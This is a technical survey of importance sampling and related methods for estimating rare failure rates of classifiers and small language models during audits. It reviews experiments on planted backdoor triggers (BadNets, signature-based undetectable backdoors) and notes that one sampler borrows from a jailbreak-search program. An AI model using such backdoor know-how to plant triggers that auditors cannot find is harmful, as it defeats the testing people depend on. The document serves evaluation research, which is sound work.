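Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all n weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined.

Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length will take more than 70 days. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, this happened twice. He first made every task four times as long on average. The 10,000 new draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimated probability was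 0.0032%, about a sixth of the estimate from the ordinary simulations. The variance of the new estimate was about 1,200 times lower than with the same number of ordinary draws.

For the even split of the message labels, the effective sample size is 510 out of 1,000, which seems adequate. But as Owen points out, the formula treats the weights as unrelated to the results, and here the failures are concentrated among the small weights. The auditor could instead compute the effective sample size over the failures alone. A typical audit finds four flagged failures with equal weights, which gives 4, the highest possible value for four failures. If the audit also finds an unflagged failure, the value drops to 1.08. The auditor would therefore see a warning only in the rare audits that find an unflagged failure.

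The self-normalised variant of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It is useful when the auditor knows the target probabilities only up to a constant factor, for example because the pool is a few months old and the auditor knows roughly which kinds of message have since become more common. With this variant, the proposal must cover every input the target covers, including those the classifier gets right, because their weights now affect the denominator.

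Normalising the weights can make estimates of rare failure rates less accurate. Hesterberg tested both versions on a 1% event, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, with 40 draws from a proposal centred on that value. The mean squared error was about 1/36 of that from random sampling with plain weights, but about 1.7 times as large with self-normalised weights. With 10% ordinary draws mixed in, it was about 1/33 of the random-sampling error with plain weights and 1/10 with self-normalised weights. He recommends the plain version for small probabilities. Normalising makes no difference to an exact 500/500 split, because the weights always have the same sum.

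Hesterberg also found that the same proposal, without the mixture, made the estimate of the variable's mean about 1,400 times more variable. Similarly, labels that an auditor collected to measure false negatives could give a poor estimate of something else, such as the share of all messages that are spam.

### When the error is silent

To report an interval, the auditor normally estimates the standard deviation from the sample. A typical audit with the even split finds four flagged failures and no unflagged ones. The estimate is 80, the estimated standard deviation is about 40, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 158. The interval happens to contain the true value of 100, but the estimated standard deviation is a fifth of the true one.

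Suppose the pool also has 500 failures with a second trigger, which recipients never report, so the true total is 600. There is still a 77% chance that the 500 unflagged labels include none of the unflagged failures. If so, the auditor again reports about 80 failures, with an interval from 2 to 158, and nothing in the data looks wrong. In the other 23% of audits, the estimate is about 2,000 or more. The estimator is still unbiased over repeated audits, but most auditors will carry out only one.

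An auditor can get a more reliable upper limit by applying the rule of three to the unflagged messages separately. Five hundred clean labels are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 5,940 failures. With 1,000 clean random labels, the limit was 3,000. Moving half the labels to the flagged messages therefore roughly doubles the number of failures that could remain undetected among the unflagged ones.

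The rule of three and other binomial limits don't apply directly to a weighted total, because each result can take several values instead of just 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues derive a limit that does. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is no higher than

the estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. The last term is a charge for large weights that could have come up but didn't, so the limit stays valid when the guide has missed something.

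However, the penalty is large at this scale. For the typical audit above, if the auditor picks the group for each label at random, W is 1.98 and the 95% limit is about 1.7%, or 17,000 messages. The last term alone would stay above the true rate of 0.01% until the auditor had about 170,000 labels. For a pool with two strata, separate limits for each stratum are much tighter.

### How many labels are enough

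In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) find that an accurate estimate needs roughly e^D draws, under conditions that they think often hold. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is calculated by dividing each failure's probability under the ideal proposal by its probability under the actual one, then averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the failures, weighted by how common they are.

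For random sampling of the message pool, the ratio is 10,000 for every failure, so e^D is also 10,000, which equals 1/P. With the even split, the ratio is 200 for the 80 flagged failures and 19,800 for the other 20, so e^D is about 500. With 1,000 labels, the standard deviation of the estimate is twice the true total, even though this e^D seems to mean that 1,000 labels are enough.

This is because e^D is a good guide only if the logarithm of the ratio is similar for most failures. The full theorem includes an allowance for the logarithm's spread, which is large in this case. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace this allowance with an exact condition for the estimate to converge to the true value as the sample grows and the failures become rarer. The ratio divided by n must approach zero for nearly all failures, weighted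 by how common they are.

This quantity is how much one such failure adds to the estimate, as a fraction of the true total. A flagged failure adds 20 when the true total is 100, or 0.2. An unflagged one adds 19.8 times the true total. The auditor would need many more than 19,800 labels to make that contribution small, and can't ignore unflagged failures, because they make up a fifth of the total.

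Beh and colleagues also show that finding many failures is necessary for a good estimate but doesn't guarantee one. With 5,000 labels split evenly, the message auditor would find about 20 failures, but there would be a 95% chance that all of them were flagged. They also prove that a draw from the proposal hits a failure with probability at least e^(−D), so a proposal close to the ideal one for measuring must also be fairly good at finding failures.

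An auditor can't use either result to decide when to stop, because calculating D requires knowing where the failures are. Owen calculated that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem for self-normalised weights would require 6.55 trillion times e^D draws to guarantee 95% confidence. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they didn't try to find the best error bounds.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it is unsound to stop sampling when the estimated variance is small, which is the common practice. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below it, whatever the target and proposal, even though some problems need far more draws than others. The sample size in the proof is too large to be practical (about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1), so they add a practical example. They drew from the distribution of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted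 the draws to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true value of the quantity being estimated was 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, but comparison with the actual error showed that it was misleading.

They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total weight instead, and accepting the sample only if this share is below, say, 1% on average. They also give a counterexample, in which the auditor draws uniformly from a large number of points, one of which has half the target probability. Until that point is drawn, all the weights are equal and the sample passes the check, even though it is missing half the target. The blogger Xi'an, in *importance sampling with infinite variance*, tried the check on another standard example and found that it could look fine just before a huge weight appeared, as could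 the effective sample size.

Checks on the weights are even less useful for a pool of messages, because the auditor chose the selection probabilities and so already knows every weight, but not which messages are failures.

### Letting the labels improve the proposal

An auditor who starts with a poor guide can improve it along the way. The best-known procedure is the cross-entropy method, which tries to minimise D within some convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves with different centres. It needs a measure of how close each input came to causing a failure:

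1. Draw a batch of inputs from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep those that came closest to failure, for example the top tenth.
3. Move the proposal to fit them, which for a bell curve means centring it on their weighted average.
4. Draw a new batch from the new proposal, and repeat with a stricter cut-off until it reaches actual failures.
5. Use a final batch to compute the weighted estimate.

The lower cut-offs are needed because the first batch usually contains no failures, so there is nothing to fit. Lower cut-offs work for a simulated aircraft, where the distance to the nearest other aircraft shows how close a flight came to a collision. Human labels on messages don't provide such a scale, because any harmful message that the classifier passed simply counts as a failure. For language models, the Alignment Research Center used gradients to guide its proposals.

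Beh and colleagues study a favourable case, where the inputs follow a bell curve and the failures are everything beyond a straight boundary. They show that the best bell-curve proposal then needs only a modest number of draws however rare the failures are, whereas random sampling needs many more than 1/P. But the proposal has to point in almost exactly the right direction. They conjecture that random sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work, because its weights can't take extreme values.

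The method can underestimate the failure probability when failures form two separate groups. In Owen's example, a failure occurs when the larger of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6. The failures form two equally likely regions, one for each variable. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal moves into one region and stays there, and the estimate is about half the true value. When a failure requires both variables to exceed 6, there is only one region and the method works.

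*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* reports the same error in a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, and falls about twice in 100,000 attempts. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Ordinary random sampling was 39% too low on average, but with a spread of 99 points, so anyone comparing the trials would have seen that it was unreliable. Comparing the cross-entropy trials would not have revealed the error, because their estimates were all too low by a similar amount.

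Adding random draws would not have reliably fixed the problem. If falls in the two directions are equally common, 25,000 ordinary simulations have about a 78% chance of containing none in the missed direction. The paper's method lets the push depend on the pendulum's current angle and speed, so one proposal can produce falls on both sides. Its estimates were 4% too low on average. The cross-entropy method can also overestimate. For a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, its estimates averaged 63% too high and varied widely, possibly because the proposal was so broad that some weights became very large.

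These are simulated control systems with continuous inputs, and their failures form a few large groups. A classifier's failures may form many more groups, with no smooth path from ordinary inputs to any of them. The figures are therefore more useful for understanding how the error arises than for estimating how large it would be for a message classifier.

Combining the rounds of an adaptive audit can introduce the same error again. Owen recommends fixing the weights in advance, in proportion to √k for round k, instead of following the textbook rule of weighting each round in inverse proportion to its variance. An auditor has only estimated variances, and a round that misses the heavily weighted failures has both a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so the textbook rule would favour rounds whose estimates are too low. If the true variance is constant across rounds, falls in proportion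 to 1/k, or falls steadily at a rate in between, the √k weights are at most 12.5% worse than the best possible weights.

### The best proposal for discovery

A tester who only wants to find a failure needs 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure. For the message pool, this is 10,000 draws with random sampling, about 740 with the Neyman allocation, about 250 with the even split, and 125 if every draw comes from the flagged messages. Drawing only flagged messages is fastest, but it gives no unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

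In *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, Cohen (2026) suggests choosing between equally fast proposals by picking the one whose discoveries each have the highest possible probability under the ordinary distribution. A search through all possible inputs, from most to least likely, would also find these inputs first. Information theorists call the effort of such a search guesswork.

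He tests the idea on long sequences of ones and zeros, in which each digit is normally a one with probability 80%. The rare event is a sequence with either at most 60% ones or between 97% and 99%. The proposal that classical theory recommends for estimation produces ones 60% of the time, and Cohen's discovery proposal produces them 99% of the time. Both find a rare sequence in about two draws. With 5,000 draws, the classical proposal also gives nearly exact estimates of how common rare sequences are. The discovery proposal's estimates are far too low because it almost never produces sequences with 60% ones or fewer, which account for most of the rare event's probability.

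The best proposal for discovery can therefore be a bad one for estimation, even when the proposal for estimation discovers failures just as fast. Cohen concludes that his method finds the most representative failures, which is hard to reconcile with this example. A sequence with 99% ones is more likely than any single sequence with 60% ones, but there are so many more sequences with 60% ones that they account for most of the rare event's probability. An engineer who studied only the discovered failures would see the less common kind. In the message pool, the criterion makes no difference, because every message has the same probability.

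## Experiments where the failure or its rate is known in advance

An audit's estimate can be badly wrong even when nothing in the sample looks odd, so researchers have to test an audit method where they already know the answer. They can plant a failure themselves, or pick a rare behaviour and measure its true rate with far more computing than the method under test uses.

### Planted triggers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding a trigger, either a bright pixel or a small pattern, to the corner of some training images and changing those images' labels. This barely affected the error rate on ordinary images, which was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's and sometimes slightly lower. When the attack aimed for a single wrong digit, the networks gave that digit for more than 99.9% of images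 with the trigger.

An auditor who tests such a network on ordinary images won't find the trigger, however many images they label. Random, top-scored and importance-weighted test sets are all drawn from a pool, so if no image in the pool has the pixel, all three have zero probability of detecting the failure. The message auditor has a chance of finding failures because their pool already contains 100.

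Testing on newly made inputs can also miss a failure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who controls the training can hide a trigger that no efficient search will find. Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier gives the attacker's answer if the input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, an auditor without the key would have to forge a signature.

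The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing time and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The theorem is about what an attacker could do, so it doesn't show that accidental triggers are hard to find. If the attacker has already used the trigger, some of the inputs that set it off may be in the auditor's pool, where a random draw is as likely to pick them as any others.

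### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured true failure rates by brute force, using language models small enough to run billions of times. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, which makes the model a classifier with 48,262 categories. They counted an output as a "failure" if it was one particular target token, even though that token might be harmless.

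The inputs came from eight distributions. One produced English words in random order, another produced Python code ending in a colon, and a third produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Each distribution generated the tokens in an input independently of one another. The resulting text is strange, but the exact probability of any input is easy to calculate, which is necessary for computing importance weights.

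For each distribution, the experiment ran three models, with one, two and four layers, on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token was output. The targets were up to 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed about 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. In 65,536 random inputs, an output with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and an output with a rate of one in a billion has a chance of about one in 15,000.

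Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately. It uses the gradient to estimate how much the target's logit would change if a different token were in that position. The method multiplies each token's ordinary probability by exp(s/T), where s is the token's average effect on the target's logit and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the method favours tokens that raise the logit. The average effect depends on the rest of the input, so the method works through 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the probabilities after each batch. The final estimate is the average over all batches. Because the method treats each position separately, it can't represent a trigger that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

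Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling samples whole inputs in proportion to their ordinary probability multiplied by exp(logit/T), where the logit is the target's logit for that input. There is no way to sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs with the right frequencies in the long run. Wu and Hilton discarded the first third of the walk, before it had settled. They adapted the step that suggests new tokens from a program that searches for text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. They note that almost any such search program could become an importance sampler, as long as the weights can be calculated.

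Both methods have to find at least one input that produces the target, or the estimate is zero. The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs and never need to see the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the 512 activations just before the final step. It splits each set of activations into two parts: the component along the direction in which the target is closest, and everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. (The final step of the model is simple enough to work this out without going through the pairs one at a time.)

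The pairing treats the two parts as independent. The method rescales the activations to make the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The pairing also reduces the number of runs only if both parts affect the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two normally distributed quantities and an output that has a probability of one in a billion. The method needs about 32,000 runs if both quantities contribute equally, about 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other, and a billion, the same as random sampling, if only one contributes.

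The fourth method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a simple baseline. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and uses the curve to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

### Scoring the estimates

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate e, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

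This measure is zero when the estimate is right. It depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value, so the same proportional error counts as much for the rarest outputs as for more common ones. It penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

Several methods often return an estimate of zero, which would have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore converted every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it, so an estimate of zero became b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, and they scored each token with a formula fitted to the other tokens. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

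| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (stands in for random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, both importance samplers did better than both extrapolation methods. The token-by-token method did worse as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied widely between kinds of text. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings had a loss of 0.55 for one type of prompt but 2.19 for Spanish text, where even Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better.

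Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithms, which is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, it corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 5 for Metropolis–Hastings and about 14 for the best constant estimate. The constant does this well only because all the targets lie in a known range, whereas an auditor with a new classifier wouldn't know whether its failure rate was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

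The conversion formula raises a more serious objection, because fitting it requires the true rates of other targets from the same distribution. If an auditor had those, they would hardly need the method. The ranking in the table therefore shows how much information each method's output contains once someone has calibrated it, which may differ from how accurate the raw output is. (The temperatures are less of a problem. Wu and Hilton tuned them on tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which ordinary sampling can measure.)

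The researchers remain interested in extrapolation even though it performed worse. Their example is a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, so importance sampling would return an estimate of zero. But anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the hash as random. That reasoning would also miss an exception that an attacker had built into the program. It works for the hash because there is good reason to think that no such exception exists.

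### When the estimate is zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with the same models, input distributions and brute-force rates, but scored the raw estimates without the conversion formula. They also fixed a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved the method's results.

Scoring raw estimates requires a loss that stays finite at zero. Theirs is the integral from p to e of

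(t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt

multiplied by p^(α − 2), so that the same relative error costs about the same at every rate. The user chooses α to reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. Larger values penalise underestimates more, and when α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss. The small number ε keeps the loss finite. A further setting gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

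The choice of ε strongly affects the loss of any method that returns zeros. Parulekar and Liu set it to 3.5 × 10^-12 when α was 1.5. For a true rate of one in ten million, the loss is then about 330 for an estimate of zero and about 3 for an estimate ten times too low. A method that is usually accurate but returns zero for a quarter of the targets will therefore have a very high average loss.

Importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest targets, because the search never found an input that produced them. The importance samplers had ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but now ranked last. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the order of the two best methods hardly changed, but the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew.

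Neither evaluation quite matches an auditor's position. An auditor can't calibrate the estimates against true rates, but also wouldn't take an estimate of zero literally, just as they wouldn't conclude that the rate is zero from a random sample with no failures. They would want an upper limit on the failure rate, which neither paper tests. Importance sampling has another advantage that a loss doesn't measure. Whenever its estimate is above zero, the auditor has an input that causes the failure, which methods that extrapolate from activations don't provide.

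### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a fifth method. It builds on adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had applied this technique to image classifiers by making many small changes to the images. Text doesn't allow arbitrarily small changes, so Parulekar and Liu change the activations near the end of the model instead:

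1. Start with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs, and score each by the gap between the target's logit and the highest competing logit.
2. Set a threshold that 40% of them pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the target's logit is the highest, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

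If 40% of samples survive each round, splitting needs 13 rounds to reach an output with a probability of one in 100,000, and 23 for one in a billion. The cross-entropy method also tightens its cut-off in stages, but it uses the stages to build a proposal distribution, whereas splitting calculates its estimate from the survival rates.

The random steps must follow a distribution of plausible activations, but the true distribution is unknown. Parulekar and Liu use an independent heavy-tailed bell curve for each of the 512 rescaled activations. The estimate is sensitive to how heavy the tails are. They tested this on 12 targets with the two-layer model and inputs of random hexadecimal characters. With the tails they chose, 8% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 92% for an ordinary bell curve. The choice mattered much less on two other input distributions. The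 steps can also lead to activations that no actual text would produce.

The table shows the average loss with equal penalties (α = 1.5) and with heavier penalties for underestimates (α = 2).

| Method | α = 1.5: one / two / four layers | α = 2: one / two / four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
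| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting was clearly best on two of the models and about level with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the third. The order reversed when underestimates were penalized more heavily. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs, so it seldom incurs the largest penalties. Splitting is less biased overall, but some of its estimates are far too low, and as with the other methods, a few such estimates can dominate the average. For the two-layer model, nearly all of Quadratic Logit Decomposition's loss of 2,017 came from the hexadecimal inputs.

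Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how the estimates will be used. A company deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might prefer a method that tends to overestimate its rate. A company that assigns reviewers according to the estimates would want less bias. But a method that overestimated on eight kinds of artificial text won't necessarily overestimate on real messages, so an auditor can't rely on its bias as a safety margin.

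The comparison also doesn't control for running time. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per target as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and roughly three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

As with the simulated pendulum, agreement between repeated runs did not mean the estimates were accurate. Parulekar and Liu made each of 264 estimates five times. For a given target, the five results were close together, even when all of them were far from the true value. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in the errors.

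The "true" rates also have errors. An output with a rate of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate is typically off by about 48%. A target also had to appear at least five times to qualify for the test. Targets near this limit are more likely to be included if chance inflated their count, which makes accurate estimates look too low. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer had a consistent advantage with equal penalties, particularly on the two-layer model. Splitting did best on the rarer targets. Among targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, a rate of about one in two million or more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was better on the two larger models.

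Zero estimates are a particular risk when the search has to cover all possible inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that avoids this by fixing a single prompt and estimating how often the model's reply to it is harmful. Their proposal distribution is the same model with its activations altered to make it less safe, and they reweight its replies to represent the original model. This needs far fewer samples than drawing replies from the original model, but it gives a failure rate for only one prompt and doesn't show which prompts to worry about.

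### Rare mistakes on easy word problems

Larger language models now answer nearly every question on old benchmarks correctly, which creates a similar problem. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time ("five nines"), but on a test of a thousand questions their scores would differ by only about one question on average. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied this with primary-school word problems. They turned nine problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. A formula gives the correct answer to every version, so they could check the models' answers mechanically, which Hamlet and Taylor thought random testing required.

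The experiment used three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question several times, and a question counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong. Using the majority answer removes most one-off slips and leaves the questions that a model gets wrong repeatedly.

These failures were highly concentrated on particular values. One template asks how many balls of a certain colour a juggler has, given two fractions. The fraction 2/7 was one of 31 options for the second blank, so it would account for about 3% of failures if they were spread evenly, but it accounted for 82% of gpt-oss's. The model would calculate 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water's part of the ratio was 1. Qwen tended to start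 converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. On another template, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 hectares or square yards, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Nobody planted these triggers or would have guessed them. But they were much easier to find than triggers in ordinary text would be, because the templates have only a few blanks, each with a short list of options.

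Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal distribution that gives each blank its own set of probabilities. The probabilities start out equal and, after each of ten rounds, move a tenth of the way towards the options that appeared in the failures, so about a third of the original even spread remains at the end. They also mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of ordinary random draws to guard against large weights, then calculated the weighted failure rate as usual.

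They measured the saving by how many times more questions a random sample would need to give an equally narrow confidence interval. With the most votes per question and 10% random draws, the saving ranged from none to a factor of 156, with a median of 4.6 over the 17 combinations of model and template. That median is close to the factor of 3.5 by which the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged messages reduces the variance in the message pool. The factor of 156 was for Gemini on the field template, and it fell to about 85 when the share of random draws rose to 30%. There was no saving for Gemini on a template where it failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more evenly spread.

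More votes usually meant larger savings, because the remaining failures were more concentrated. On one template, the saving for Qwen rose from a factor of 3.7 with four votes to 16.4 with sixteen. These factors count each question once, however many times the model has to answer it.

These savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and total sample size and reported the most efficient. They considered only combinations whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in about 99 of 100 repeated trials. Checking this required the true rate, which they could approximate because they had already stored the models' answers to all the questions. An auditor with a new model would have to choose a batch size without this check, and might choose one that gives a narrow interval that misses the true rate.

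The lowest failure rate the study could estimate was about 1.7 in 10,000, some 17 times the one in 100,000 implied by "five nines" in its title. The comparison of methods excludes nine combinations of model and template in which Kim and colleagues detected no mistakes by gpt-oss or Gemini. This omission matters because their method can't start adapting its proposal until a batch contains a failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a batch of 500 questions has a 0.5% chance of containing a failure, and even their largest batch, 100,000 questions, has only a 63% chance.

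Where the study could measure failure rates, it distinguished models that look identical on ordinary tests. On one template with sixteen votes, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed on 0.061% of questions, Gemini on 0.033% and gpt-oss on 0.025%. The learned proposal also helps identify triggers, since the options it gives the highest probabilities are the ones that appeared most often in failures. Kim and colleagues suggest using them as extra training data.

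### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A company may test a few thousand queries before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk at the larger scale from the smaller sample. For each query in a random set, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that the model behaves badly on that query. They then extrapolate from the highest values using extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They report that the forecasts can work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

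This method combines random sampling with selection by score. The highest-risk queries in a random sample are informative about future traffic because the sample's size indicates roughly how unusual they are, which would not be true of an arbitrary collection. The method needs a score that varies smoothly from query to query. If a classifier gives the same message the same verdict every time, its elicitation probability is always 0 or 1, although an auditor could perhaps use the distance between its harm score and the threshold instead.

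It also needs future failures to follow the same trend as the sample. A random thousand messages from the pool usually include none with the trigger, an odd spelling. If the classifier handles all other messages correctly and by a wide margin, the trend among them will suggest that failures are extremely rare, regardless of how it handles messages with the trigger. Parulekar and Liu think their method could supply more careful estimates of each query's elicitation probability, but these would not change this.

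### Failures that nobody has specified

In all these experiments, someone defined the failure before the test began, whether as a target token, a wrong sum or an image with a bright pixel. The results therefore show how well a method estimates the rate of a specified failure, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an auditor would have thought to look for it.

One answer is to broaden the definition of failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could judge each output, for example by checking code for bugs. This would cover bugs that nobody had thought of, but the estimate would include the judge's mistakes. If real bugs are rare, these mistakes could far outnumber them, as labelling errors do in a random sample of messages. Importance sampling could make this worse, because a search for code that the judge labels as buggy will also find correct code that it has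 mislabelled.

Another approach is to test every possible failure in turn. For the small language models, this would mean estimating the rate of each of the 48,262 tokens. The importance samplers need a separate search for every token, so at 65,536 runs each, they would need about 3.2 billion runs in total. Brute-force sampling measured all the tokens at once with 4.3 billion runs. Most of the saving therefore depends on knowing in advance which token to test. Quadratic Logit Decomposition can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every token, so its saving doesn't depend on this.

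Known-answer tests also over-represent failures that are common enough to measure. Wu and Hilton left out tokens that appeared fewer than five times in 4.3 billion runs, and Kim and colleagues left out templates on which a model made no detectable mistakes. A method's performance on the remaining cases is weak evidence of how it would perform on the excluded ones, where an auditor would have no other way to check the answer.

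## Experiments on labelled test pools

Most researchers who compare ways of choosing test examples use a dataset that people have already labelled, rather than planting failures or running a model billions of times. They train a classifier on part of the dataset and hide the labels of the rest, which becomes the pool. With each sampling scheme, they pick a small test set from the pool, reveal the labels for those examples only, and estimate the classifier's accuracy. They then reveal all the labels, calculate the true accuracy on the pool, and check how far off the estimate was. They also count the failures in the test set.

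A single audit could give an accurate estimate by luck, so researchers repeat the audit many times with new random draws. They usually summarize the results with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. A few very bad estimates can make the RMSE large.

The failures in these experiments are real mistakes by classifiers, but the pool has to be new to the classifier. Guerriero and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers for a standard set of photographs scored 3% to 15% lower on new images than their published accuracy. They therefore trained their own networks from scratch and kept the pool separate.

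### Eight schemes on the same images

*DeepSample* used nine image classifiers, three trained on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs in 10 categories) and CIFAR100 (similar photographs in 100 categories). The pools contained 60,500, 33,500 and 15,000 images respectively. The best network was right 94.8% of the time and the worst 57.4%. The main experiment ran 30 audits of 200 labels each for every combination of network, scheme and score.

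Six of the eight schemes rely on a score. Guerriero and colleagues tried three scores: the classifier's lack of confidence, and two measures of "surprise" calculated from activations, LSA and DSA. LSA is high when an image's activations are rare, and DSA is high when an image is far from others in its predicted category and close to images in a different one. The table shows the average number of failures among the 200 labelled images when the score was lack of confidence.

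| Scheme | How it chooses images | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Equal chances | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | Makes the sample's activations resemble the pool's | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| GBS | Gives each label to the stratum where it should reduce the variance most | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | Neyman allocation, with the spread of scores in place of the unknown spread of failures | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
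| SUPS | In proportion to the score | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC-S | Splits the pool at random into 200 groups and draws one image from each, in proportion to the score | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| 2-UPS | Picks a stratum in proportion to its total score, then a random image from it | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | Mixes random draws with draws that favour scores above a threshold | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

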